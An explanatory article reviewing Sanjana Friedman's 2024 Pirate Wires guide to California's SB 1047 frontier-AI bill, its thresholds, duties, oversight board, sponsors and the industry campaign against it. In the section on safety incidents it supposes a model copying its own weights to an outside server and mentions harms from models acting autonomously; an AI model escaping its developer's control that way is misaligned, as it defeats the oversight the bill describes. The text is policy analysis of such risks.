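# Sanjana Friedman's Pirate Wires coverage of AI regulation and SB 1047

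## Sanjana Friedman, Pirate Wires and the California AI bill

Sanjana Friedman is a San Francisco writer who covered California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, for the online magazine Pirate Wires in 2024. The bill, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test whether their systems could help cause a disaster. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Friedman's Pirate Wires guide, *California's Controversial AI Bill*, explained the bill's rules, backers and prospects. It was published on 17 July 2024, after the state Senate had approved the bill but before the Assembly had voted.

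The guide is useful mainly as a record of how a magazine close to the technology industry explained the bill to the people it would have regulated. Friedman opens by telling developers to prepare themselves, and her readers probably included many of the founders and investors then arguing about the bill. A signed guide to one bill is too little evidence to conclude that she shares every opinion in Pirate Wires' strongly opinionated house voice, most of which belongs to its founder, though readers who know that voice may assume she does.

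### Friedman's career

According to the Manhattan Institute's profile page, *Sanjana Friedman*, she has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Stanford and an M.Phil in history and philosophy of science from Cambridge, where she graduated with distinction and wrote a thesis on Claude Bernard, the nineteenth-century French physiologist. Friedman is now a fellow of the institute, a free-market think tank in New York, and a contributing editor of its magazine, City Journal. The magazine's page, also titled *Sanjana Friedman*, has the same biography and lists her subjects as San Francisco, technology and the state of California. She also works as a writer and researcher at Y Combinator, which invests in and trains very young startups.

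Both biographies mention Pirate Wires only as a place where her work has appeared, without giving a job title or dates. The *Pirate Wires* entry in Reletter's newsletter directory lists her among four authors and describes her as "writing about san francisco".

Friedman has also covered San Francisco politics for Pirate Wires. She wrote about the cost of the city's permanent housing for homeless people and about the research behind the claim that most of them come from the city. She considered that research too flawed and too ideological to take seriously. Another article traced the money in the Dream Keeper Initiative, a racial equity programme for which the city had announced it would take $120 million from its police department. SB 1047 fit this beat because its author, Senator Scott Wiener, is a San Francisco Democrat. Friedman used some of the same methods to cover the bill as in her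 city reporting, examining the sponsors' backgrounds and funding and pointing out which of the officials who would enforce the law were unelected.

### Pirate Wires and the "tech right"

Mike Solana started Pirate Wires as a single newsletter in the summer of 2020. In the note that opened the Pirate Wires website, he recalls watching San Francisco "crumble" from lockdown and disagreeing with nearly everything he read about it in the press. He hired writers and editors, added more newsletters, and eventually moved the business off Substack, in which he is an investor. The magazine is paywalled and has more than 100,000 subscribers. According to *About Us*, its newsletters include The Industry, which covers the business "(and drama)" of technology. Friedman's guide ran there. Pirate Wires has also had a newsletter on San Francisco politics since November 2023, when Solana (2023) promised in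 *Welcome to Dolores Park* to bring readers weekly stories from City Hall and the city's activists.

Solana runs the magazine while working in venture capital. When Suderman (2022) interviewed him for the libertarian magazine Reason, in *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes*, he was a vice president of Founders Fund, which had invested in Airbnb and Stripe, and ran its branding. *Mike Solana*, a short biography from the Foundation for American Innovation, also lists the firm's conferences and podcast among his duties and mentions an earlier job editing non-fiction at Penguin. Founders Fund and its co-founder, Peter Thiel, invested in Pirate Wires, though Solana says the company is independent. The editor's other employer makes its money from technology companies, but none of this shows that investors influenced what the magazine published about SB 1047.

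He has never pretended to be neutral about them. About two weeks before Friedman's guide came out, Solana (2024), in *We Are the Media Now*, wrote that a publication which stands for everything stands for nothing, and that readers trust journalists more when the journalists share their biases. He urged people in the industry to stop giving stories to reporters who hate them and to send the stories to him instead. He also pointed out, fairly, that he criticises technology companies all the time, including Apple and Google. Much of that criticism, however, reflects a single point of view. His complaint against Apple, for instance, is that it gave in to its activist employees.

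Observers often place the magazine and its audience in the "tech right", a label used loosely for people in and around the technology industry who oppose progressive politics and most regulation of technology, though they disagree on other things. The *Pirate Wires* entry on Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates the politics of news outlets, describes the magazine as leaning right, with a libertarian and pro-technology outlook. Other publications have called it conservative and even "MAGA-adjacent". Its choice of targets fits these descriptions. Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024), an excerpt from a longer article on pro-technology media, lists the magazine's attacks on Anthony Fauci, diversity programmes at Google and elsewhere, Disney, and the chief executive of National Public Radio.

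Solana's politics are harder to classify. *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024), RealClearBooks' extract from a profile in The Atlantic, reports that he dismissed the court cases against Donald Trump as show trials and liked the idea of J. D. Vance in the White House, but also called Trump "the greatest clown in human history". In his July 2024 essay, Solana said that a related label, "techno optimistic", was not an insult but did not describe him. He also doubted that the industry had moved very far to the right, noting that a few prominent venture capitalists had publicly backed Trump but that donations from venture capitalists had not changed meaningfully.

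The phrase "tech right" appears in neither that essay nor Friedman's guide. Opposition to SB 1047 would be a poor reason to apply the label to her, since the early opponents included the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group that describes itself as centre-left, and a Democratic governor vetoed the bill.

### The bill up to July 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent rare but very large harms from frontier models, meaning AI models among the most capable of their time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, described the bill's purpose as guardrails against the "more catastrophic possibilities" that experts had raised alarms about. The bill's examples were weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that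 did at least $500 million of damage, and comparable damage by a model acting on its own. These provisions did not cover ordinary complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software or false news stories.

A law of this kind needs a way to identify the models it covers before anyone knows what they can do. Wiener's bill used the amount of computing that went into training them, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The threshold was 10^26 FLOPs.

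The April analysis contains another figure that helps to give a sense of the scale. The bill also placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters, which it defined as sets of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running flat out, would take a million seconds to perform 10^26 operations, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum and so take longer. (The abbreviation causes some confusion here, since people use "FLOPS" for operations per second as well as for a total. The threshold for models was a total.)

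No model had reached the threshold by July. Friedman put the largest training run to date, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at around 5 × 10^25 operations, half of what the bill required. She said the computing used for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year and expected several models to pass the threshold within about a year. That forecast was modest by her figures, because computing that grows at that rate doubles every five or six months. She also correctly called computing power only a "rough proxy" for what a model can do, a limitation the bill's drafters had tried to allow for. The March version included models that had used less computing but could be expected to perform about as well on common tests. By July the bill no longer included that alternative, and a newly trained model was a "covered model", and so subject to the bill, only if its training used more than 10^26 operations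 and cost more than $100 million.

The bill would have required safety testing and precautions for these models and created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. It would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who could not afford their own, and protected employees who reported dangers.

Wiener argued for acting in California largely because nothing firmer existed elsewhere. The leading companies had promised the White House and several foreign governments that they would test their models, but the promises were voluntary. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported in August that he told startup founders he had no confidence that the federal government would act, and that he noted the Republican platform's promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. He also thought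 the companies' good intentions were not enough, since nobody could know who would be running them in five years or what pressure for profit they would face. He cited California's 2018 privacy law as a precedent, saying that technology companies had warned then that everyone would leave the state, but they had stayed. This is a reasonable answer to the threat that companies would leave, though it has little bearing on whether the AI rules were good.

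Three organisations co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they formally backed it and helped its author develop it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is part of the AI safety movement, made up of researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Encode Justice organises young people against harms from AI. Economic Security California Action (Friedman's guide orders the words slightly differently) comes from a campaign for a guaranteed income and checks on corporate power, so not all the sponsors came to the bill out of fear that AI would escape human control.

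According to Friedman, the Action Fund's main funder was Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good and has been a major source of money for work on AI risk.

SB 1047 moved easily through its early stages. In April the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed "a host of tech companies" and labour organisations as supporters, and the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations as opponents. The full Senate approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Friedman writes that news of the vote set off a flurry of infighting online among people in technology. Amendments followed, and in June the Assembly's privacy committee recommended stronger protection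 for whistleblowers, shortly after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had asked for it in a public letter. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill in early July.

When Friedman wrote, the bill still had to pass the Assembly's Appropriations Committee and a vote of the full Assembly. She expected it to pass both easily and thought the only open question was whether Newsom would veto it. He had not taken a position. At an AI symposium in May, he had warned against over-regulating and said in the same remarks that California had an obligation to lead.

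### Y Combinator's campaign against the bill

Y Combinator, where Friedman now works, was among the bill's most prominent opponents that summer. It circulated a letter to lawmakers, signed by more than 130 startup founders, warning that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". Meta and Google also sent letters, but according to The Markup, Y Combinator's went further, most strikingly in claiming that developers could go to jail merely for failing to foresee how others might misuse their software.

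Wiener disputed this. The bill required developers of covered models to submit their test results to the state and made it perjury to lie about a model's design or testing, which is very different from punishing a failure of foresight. The letter's complaint that the bill was vague was stronger, since a developer who must certify something under oath has good reason to want to know exactly what it means. Few startups would ever spend $100 million on training a model, but opponents also argued that the rules would hurt small companies indirectly, because large developers might stop giving their models away for others to build on if they feared liability for what others did with them.

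Wiener went to Y Combinator in July to defend the bill. He thanked its critics for comments that had led to amendments and said he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division.

Like this campaign, Friedman's guide criticizes the bill and objects to its vagueness, but these similarities do not establish a connection. She does not mention Y Combinator in the guide, and she credits the vagueness objection to the computer scientist Andrew Ng. *People*, Y Combinator's staff list, has her in the media team, separate from the public policy staff. Neither that list nor her two biographies give the date she joined, and nothing in the biographies places her at the company in July 2024.

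## Her July 2024 guide to SB 1047

Friedman called her guide a cheat sheet, and most of it is description. Her objections appear in the bullet points at the top and in a few short passages further down. She thought the duties were too vague, that developers would have to swear to things experts disagree about, that unelected officials would gain too much power, and that the bill would reach well beyond California. These objections all concern the bill's method, and she does not argue at any length about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

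When she wrote, the current version of the bill was dated 3 July. FastDemocracy reports that the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 1 on 2 July, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists no newer version until 19 August. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2024) analysis, prepared for a hearing on 18 June, is the fullest official account. It describes the previous version but is a fair guide to the July text too. Context Fund, an AI policy workgroup critical of the bill, complained in its *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* that the July amendments changed the cost threshold and did "little else".

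### Reach beyond California

Friedman begins by arguing that California matters so much to the AI industry that the bill would have national and probably international effects. Her evidence is a remark by Wiener, who she says "smugly replied" to critics that a lab could not escape the law by leaving the state, because it applied to any developer doing business there.

Wiener made the remark in an open letter of 1 July to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). The debate was already heated, and a few days later he told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Friedman's quotation omits a clause about where companies have their headquarters, without changing his meaning. The context matters more, because Y Combinator's complaint was nearly the opposite of Friedman's.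 Y Combinator had said that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burdens, which would give everyone a reason to leave, while Friedman objected that those companies could not escape the bill. Friedman was right about this, and Y Combinator had misread the bill.

Supporters answered that state laws often bind out-of-state firms. Wiener cited California's privacy law as an example, and Friedman reports his point but never explains why the bill's reach beyond California would be a fault. Whether one state should write the rules for a national industry before Congress does is a harder question, and an opponent could build a serious case on it. The California Chamber of Commerce, for instance, told the Assembly that the bill would create inconsistencies with federal rules. Friedman only alludes to this problem. Her bullet point on the subject also calls the bill an "extrajudicial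 compliance mechanism". "Extrajudicial" means outside the courts, and the Attorney General would have had to go to court to enforce the bill, so she probably meant "extraterritorial".

### Which models the bill covered

After a paragraph on the bill's backers, Friedman turns to the text, which she recommends reading in full. She quotes two definitions of a covered model. The first applied to new models and set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. The second included any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, often to make it better at a particular job. She has both definitions right, and *California Looks to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier AI Models* (2024), a summary by the law firm Orrick from two days after her guide, gives the same numbers.

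Friedman does not explain that the second threshold, for fine-tuning, determined who was responsible for a model. For example, if a company spends $120 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the model exceeds both limits and is covered. If a second company fine-tunes a copy with 1 × 10^25 operations, which is below the fine-tuning threshold, the result is only a "covered model derivative", and the first company remains responsible for it. If the second company uses 4 × 10^25 operations instead, it counts as the developer of a new covered model and takes on the duties itself.

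Supporters relied heavily on these thresholds. In her first bullet point, Friedman reports that critics found the bill onerous and likely to stifle innovation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already answered that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because they affected only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz made the same argument about the August version, telling developers below the thresholds that the law did not apply to them, apart from some whistleblower protections.

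The reply is right for companies that train models from scratch. Fine-tuning was less clear-cut, because the July text had no dollar figure for it. In the example, the second company becomes a regulated developer after spending about $24 million at the first company's prices. Few startups could afford that, but it is well short of $100 million. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a think tank's review of the critics' claims, says Andreessen Horowitz misconstrued the bill by claiming that fine-tuning counted regardless of training costs. The firm was partly right about the July wording, and the final bill included a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

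Friedman also says that from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could modify "these thresholds as it sees fit". This overstates the Division's power. It could reset the two operation counts, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold. The Division's regulations also had to reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and it had to consider the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. The committee called its discretion "considerably constrained". The limits were again weakest for fine-tuning, which had no dollar minimum, so a lower operation count could have brought in fairly small teams. Andrew Ng raised this danger in a public letter, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*.

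### What developers would have had to do

Friedman lists five duties that would apply "before beginning training", but only three of them did. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that identified tests for the risk of critical harm. The other two applied later. From 2028 a developer would need a certificate from an outside auditor before releasing a model, and would have to certify its compliance every year for as long as the model stayed in use.

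Friedman describes the shutdown rule more accurately than many critics did. Some opponents feared that every downloaded copy of a model would need a kill switch, but she correctly writes that the rule covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. The bill's wording left some room for confusion because, as Brookings points out, it did not apply that limit to "a covered model" itself until the final amendments.

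Friedman leaves out the bill's strongest rule, which required developers to assess before release whether a finished model could cause a critical harm, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. An earlier draft had told developers to "refrain" from releasing such models, but the committee thought this might only mean trying not to, and replaced it with a plain prohibition. Friedman also doesn't mention the fines, which in the June version could reach 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For the $120 million model, counting only the computing, those fines would be $12 million and $36 million. Both omissions make the bill look milder than it was. Since Friedman was a critic of the bill, this suggests she was saving space more than slanting the guide.

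### Safety incidents

The guide's clearest mistake is its description of safety incidents, which developers would have had to report to the Division within 72 hours of learning of them. The first of Friedman's three examples is a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which she says would count whether or not the behaviour was "deleterious". If she were right, the rule would have been close to unworkable. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, take many small steps that nobody specifically asked for, such as renaming a file or looking something up, and developers would have had to report all of them.

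Friedman omits that, under the June text, an event was a safety incident only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". This condition opened the definition, so it applied to everything on the list, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the failure of safety controls. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, gives the same condition in its account of the later bill. Since the condition was there before and after July, the version Friedman was describing almost certainly had it too, and so would not have counted an unrequested but harmless action.

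Her claim would be right if it meant only that the behaviour itself did not have to do any damage. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server and nothing further happened, the developer would probably have had to report it, because a model outside its developer's control is more likely to contribute to a disaster. But most readers will have taken her to mean something much broader. The redrafting may explain the mistake. An older draft seems to have attached a condition about risk directly to the item on autonomous behaviour, and the June amendments removed it because the list's opening line now applied it to every item. Anyone who read that item alone would have found no mention of risk.

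Friedman makes a smaller change to the definition of critical harm. Where the bill deals with disasters caused by a model acting on its own, she describes the model as engaging in "[deleterious] conduct", inserting the adjective herself. The June text required conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it with the necessary intent. Courts have far more experience deciding what is a felony than what is deleterious, so her paraphrase makes the bill sound vaguer than it was, just before she criticises it for being vague.

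### Vague duties and sworn statements

Friedman takes her objections about vague duties and sworn statements from Ng. She credits him in the body of the guide but makes the same claims in her own voice in the bullet points at the top. She introduces him as "the head of Google Brain", Google's AI research group. Ng helped found Google Brain and led it in its early years, but he left Google long before 2024. Google merged the group into Google DeepMind in 2023. The mistake matters a little because it makes an outside critic look like a senior figure at one of the companies the bill would have regulated.

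Ng's letter is more specific than Friedman's summary of his views. He cites the duty to protect a model in ways that are "appropriate in light of the risks" and asks how a team could know what was appropriate when leading researchers disagree. He also worries that a company might take precautions that seemed reasonable at the time, then face a jury years later, after opinion had shifted. Friedman leaves out the jury argument and his two larger claims, that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and that the bill was an attack on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify.

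The charge of vagueness is usually answered by pointing out that "reasonable" is a familiar word in law. Brookings notes that the standard of reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent behind it and already applied to AI developers. This reply fits the final bill better than the version Friedman read, because legislators didn't switch to reasonable care until August. The July version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk. The bill specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty, but Brookings accepts that the phrase was less well established than reasonable care and probably more demanding.

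Some people sympathetic to the bill admitted that parts of it were imprecise. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post about an earlier draft, considered what would happen if a stranger spent tens of millions of dollars on training someone else's model further. The post called the law "kind of vague" about this and said the original developer would have to trust a judge to be sensible. The fixed threshold for fine-tuning later dealt with that case but left a gap below the threshold.

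The Assembly committee, which favoured the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of copies that other people had fine-tuned. It used leaked figures, which it warned might not be reliable, that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of the original data. But the bill could leave the first developer responsible until someone else had used nearly a third as much computing as the original training. The committee's remedy was to let the Division adjust the thresholds as evidence came in. The committee's doubts support the charge that the bill's duties were impractical better than anything in Friedman's guide does.

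But some of the vagueness had a purpose. Nobody knew which tests would reveal dangerous abilities in models that did not yet exist, so the bill let each developer design its own protocol and left the Division to issue guidance. A more exact law might soon have been out of date. Friedman's complaint about vagueness is in tension with her complaint about regulators, because the obvious way to make the duties clearer was to have regulators spell them out.

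Friedman says that "AI researchers" would have to sign the sworn statements, but the June text required the signature of the chief technology officer or someone more senior. That officer would certify that the company had complied, describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, and assess the risk that the company's precautions would prove insufficient. The statement could therefore acknowledge some risk. But the bill also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so an officer who certified compliance was in effect swearing that the model posed no such risk. Friedman's summary is fair on that point. Her use of GPT-4 to show how much experts disagree is weaker, because by her own figures GPT-4 was too small for the bill to cover.

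The penalty for a false statement was perjury, which requires a knowing lie, as Wiener had told Y Combinator. Brookings agrees and adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury, although some people feared that an ambitious one might use it against a company. Even Ng accepts that intent matters, since he suggests that developers could take expert advice to show that they had not meant to lie. An honest officer would have had little to fear from the criminal law. Ng's question about how anyone could sign in good conscience is harder to answer. But the officer would mainly have been swearing to what the company had tested and concluded, and could do that in good conscience even if experts disagreed about what the model might do.

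### The new board and division

SB 1047 would have created a five-member Board of Frontier Models, within the state's Government Operations Agency, to supervise the Division. Friedman stresses that its members would all be "unelected appointees", which is accurate, though elected politicians would have chosen them. Under the June version of the bill, the governor would have appointed three members, from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed one each.

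This objection comes mainly from the Context Fund, which complained of the agency's "unilateral power to set standards" and its lack of term limits. "Cabal of bureaucrats" is Friedman's own phrase. She also stretches the Fund's claim by adding a power to enforce standards. The Division could not take a developer to court itself, but it could advise the Attorney General, who could. Several other powers on her list were also advisory. The Division would draft model jury instructions, but the Judicial Council could decline to adopt them. It would appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to declare an AI emergency, and the governor would decide.

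Friedman still had reason to worry about how much power the Division would have. It would have accredited the auditors, charged developers fees to cover its costs and, from 2027, decided how much computing brought a model under the law. The Assembly committee acknowledged that its amendments let the Division determine who was subject to the bill and how strictly to enforce compliance, so it added the board to make the process accountable and open to the public. Ng thought such a small board would be an easy target for lobbyists. That is a better objection than the lack of elections, and giving the industry a seat would not have solved the problem.

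Friedman gives CalCompute one neutral sentence, saying the bill would establish it. The June text was more tentative, since the Department of Technology would first have hired consultants to plan the computing cluster, including how to choose the projects that could use it. The department could also have accepted private donations towards the cost.

### Biden's order and Colorado's law

Near the end of the guide, Friedman writes that SB 1047 was "not the first legislation of its kind" in the country. Her first precedent is President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which was not legislation. She says it made all American models trained with more than 10^26 operations subject to regulation by the Secretary of Commerce. The number is right, but Orrick describes the order's requirements at that threshold as reporting requirements. Reporting on a model to the government is a much lighter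 duty than passing an audit or holding back an unsafe release.

Her second precedent is Colorado's SB-205, which she calls an "AI safety" bill, in quotation marks. Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, gives the bill's title as Consumer Protections for Interactions with Artificial Intelligence, which suggests a rather different aim from preventing mass casualties. Both comparisons make SB 1047 look less novel than it was. If anything, that helped Wiener, who presented SB 1047 as a "light touch" version of what the large labs had already promised to do.

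## What Pirate Wires published on the AI safety movement and AI bias

Friedman's only writing about the AI safety movement is two short paragraphs in her guide, on SB 1047's co-sponsors and its other registered supporters. Pirate Wires published much harsher articles about the same people that summer. Those articles refer readers to her guide for background, and the magazine's site shows her headline and byline next to at least one of them, so readers can easily mistake them for hers.

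### Who backed the bill

Friedman names Open Philanthropy as the main funder of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. She describes Encode Justice as an organisation of people under 25 and adds in brackets that this explains the teenagers her readers may have seen defending the bill on X. She describes Economic Security California Action more drily. She also cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer critical of the safety movement, who observed that the other registered supporters included a German think tank on AI risk, a Swedish startup and a handful of graphic design firms.

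Friedman never claims that the money bought anything or that the supporters were unserious, but her choice of which supporters to describe will probably lead readers to think the bill's support was thin and a little odd. She focuses on a billionaire's nonprofit, some teenagers and a few graphic designers, mentions "various other AI safety groups" only in passing, and leaves out the labour organisations and technology companies that the Senate Judiciary Committee had listed in April. She names a prominent scientist who criticised the bill and none who supported it. She does link to the full list of supporters and give the page number.

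She doesn't use the phrase "effective altruism" in the guide. Many of her readers would have made the connection from Open Philanthropy's name, but she doesn't state it or explain why a co-founder of Facebook would pay for work on AI risk.

Friedman's funding claim is hard to judge because she gives no figure. Two later Pirate Wires articles put Open Philanthropy's grants at about $10 million, but those grants went to the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit that set up the Action Fund as its lobbying arm. The Center wanted a separate body because American tax law restricts lobbying by charities. Friedman may well be right about the money, but grants to the Center do not show who paid for the Action Fund. She blurs the two organizations by using the Center's abbreviation, CAIS, for the fund.

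### Could a co-sponsor profit from the law?

On 19 July, two days after the guide came out, Brandon Gorrell wrote in Pirate Wires that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, might have helped write a law that would create customers for his own business. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company that had launched publicly that week.

Gorrell's reasoning begins with Wiener, who contacted the Center about regulating AI. The Center set up the Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill and, according to Gorrell, wrote it "in all but name". The bill required outside audits of large models, and companies facing an audit would want tools to help them pass. Gray Swan's first two products, Shade and Cygnet, might meet that demand. Hendrycks could therefore make money from the bill, and he would also gain a great deal of power over the industry if it came to treat his company's tests as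 the standard for safety.

The claim about who wrote the bill is weaker than Gorrell suggests. He relies mainly on Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, who said on a podcast in May that Wiener had asked the co-sponsors to help flesh out the bill. Calvin also said that they gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Gorrell sets this aside as possibly a matter of semantics, but co-sponsors normally give such help. He also points out that Hendrycks had posted a detailed defence of the bill and testified for it on 2 July. This shows that Hendrycks knew the bill well and wanted it to pass, but not that he wrote it.

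Gorrell's argument about the market is stronger. Hendrycks had told his critics that the audits would resemble an accounting firm's, checking whether a developer had done what it said it did and not whether its testing was good enough, and that Gray Swan had no plan to offer them. Gorrell answered that such an auditor needs records to check, and that a tool like Shade could supply them. He could have made a stronger case, since the testing duties would have applied years before the audits did. Still, the market would have been small at first, and any company that could afford to train a covered model could also afford to build its own tests.

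The prediction about power is mostly speculation. Gorrell notes that Gray Swan had won a British government contract worth about £129,000 and suggests this put the company in a good position to sponsor similar legislation in Britain, but one small contract is weak evidence for that.

Pirate Wires corrected the article twice. It withdrew the original claim that the Frontier Model Division could designate the outside auditors. This slightly weakens the argument, because an office that picked the auditors could have steered business towards a favoured company. However, the bill's June text did give the Division a role in accrediting them.

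The other correction concerned the order of events. Calvin told the magazine that the Center created the Action Fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". According to the revised article, Wiener contacted the Center, the Center set up the fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor. This still differs slightly from Calvin's account, in which the request to co-sponsor came before the fund was created. In both versions, Wiener approached the Center first.

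Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July that it had no position on SB 1047, was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and would not design its products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. It also said Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

The denial does not fully address Gorrell's charge. His best point was that developers might buy Gray Swan's tools to prepare for an audit, which they could do even if the tools were not designed for the regulation. Hendrycks's divestment is a better response, because it meant he could no longer profit from the bill through shares in Gray Swan. He gave up the shares while the bill still had a good chance of passing, which is some evidence that money was not his reason for supporting it.

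A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quoted a line, apparently from the blog's own account of the bill, saying that Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after "trolls" tried to turn it into a conflict of interest. The commenter objected that the critics may simply have noticed a real one, which seems right. If the stake was worth anything like $20 million, reporters had good reason to ask about it, even if Hendrycks's motives were honest.

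### Why Wiener persisted

The coverage then turned from Hendrycks to Wiener. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published on 21 August, Dean W. Ball, an AI policy writer who opposed the bill, asked why Wiener, a San Francisco politician who hoped to go to Congress, would alienate the technology industry. Ball blamed effective altruists' long influence over Wiener and the California legislature's view of itself as the country's technology regulator.

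Ball's evidence for the influence starts with housing. Wiener had championed the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement for more homebuilding since at least 2018, and Open Philanthropy was that movement's first institutional funder. By late 2023 it had given around $5 million to YIMBY efforts. That included $500,000 given to California YIMBY before the group sponsored SB 10, a housing bill by Wiener that became law in 2021. Given this history, Ball is not surprised that Wiener shares the effective altruists' position on AI.

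This shows that Wiener and Open Philanthropy had allies in common, but not that the housing money changed his views on AI or anything else. A politician who already wanted more housing would have worked with California YIMBY whoever funded it. Ball also says that the Center and Hendrycks drafted SB 1047 "in all but name", but he refers readers to Pirate Wires' earlier reporting for the details and adds no independent evidence. He mentions that Hendrycks planned to divest, but not that Gray Swan had denied any intention of doing compliance audits.

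A supporters' account, published on Astral Codex Ten after the veto, partly supports Ball. It describes a woman who was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. A few months later, she heard that he had taken it to heart and was thinking about what he could do. So people worried about AI risk did help interest Wiener in the subject, but they seem to have done it partly by persuading him, which is less sinister than the influence Ball describes.

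Ball contrasts Sacramento with Washington. Starting in autumn 2023, the US Senate held a series of forums in which more than 150 people took part, including the physicist Max Tegmark and Andrew Ng, who disagree about whether to fear an AI catastrophe. In May 2024 the Senate's AI working group published a report that, in Ball's reading, largely advised against rushing into onerous rules. He says Sacramento had no such process, and that legislators there listened to the safety groups because nobody else had turned up.

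By August, Wiener had heard from the bill's critics and had amended it in response to some of their objections. But Ball may be right that the order mattered. The safety groups were there when the bill took shape, and most of the critics came later, when they could only ask for changes to a design they would never have chosen.

Ball's other explanation, that California's legislators see themselves as national regulators, can explain much of Wiener's behaviour without any influence from effective altruists. Ball quotes Wiener on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally: "Congress won't act. It's why we handle tech regulation in CA." The same reasoning would apply to AI. Ball also cites a European Union official's estimate that SB 1047 and two other California bills together covered 70 to 80 per cent of what was in the EU's AI Act. The other two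 dealt with algorithmic bias and deepfakes, so the legislators' interest in regulating AI went well beyond the safety movement's main concerns.

### The campaign against the bill

Ball wrote that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism had opposed SB 1047 for months. He listed academics such as Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, as well as venture capitalists, startup founders, large technology companies and Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. He acknowledged that two very senior researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, lent the safety movement credibility. Wiener answered that the critics were only the "loudest voices" and that most Californians sided with him.

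Pluribus News reported that more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, and that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a tally from a Senate analysis. These figures give Ball some support, but the tally counts only those who registered a position, and an organised industry can produce many letters. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a Bay Area nonprofit that favours regulating technology companies, told Pluribus News she was astonished at how the "AI hype machine" had turned on the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Fortune in July that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

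The largest companies had taken part directly. According to The Markup, the bill drew more disdain from the industry than any of the dozens of other AI bills in California that year, and Meta told lawmakers that it would "deter AI innovation in California". LeCun, whom Ball lists with the academics, was also Meta's chief AI scientist. The Nation (2024) quotes him asking in June whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". On the day of the Assembly vote, The American Prospect wrote that the industry had "pulled out all the stops", and that the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of the bill, was promoting a poll in which a plurality of likely voters opposed it. That poll at least casts doubt on Wiener's claim to speak for most Californians.

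Friedman, Gorrell and Ball all examine the money or interests behind the bill's supporters, but none of them gives the same attention to its opponents, many of whom would have had to pay to comply with it. Having a financial stake doesn't make the opponents wrong, but if a nonprofit's grants are relevant to what it says about AI, so are a venture capital firm's investments.

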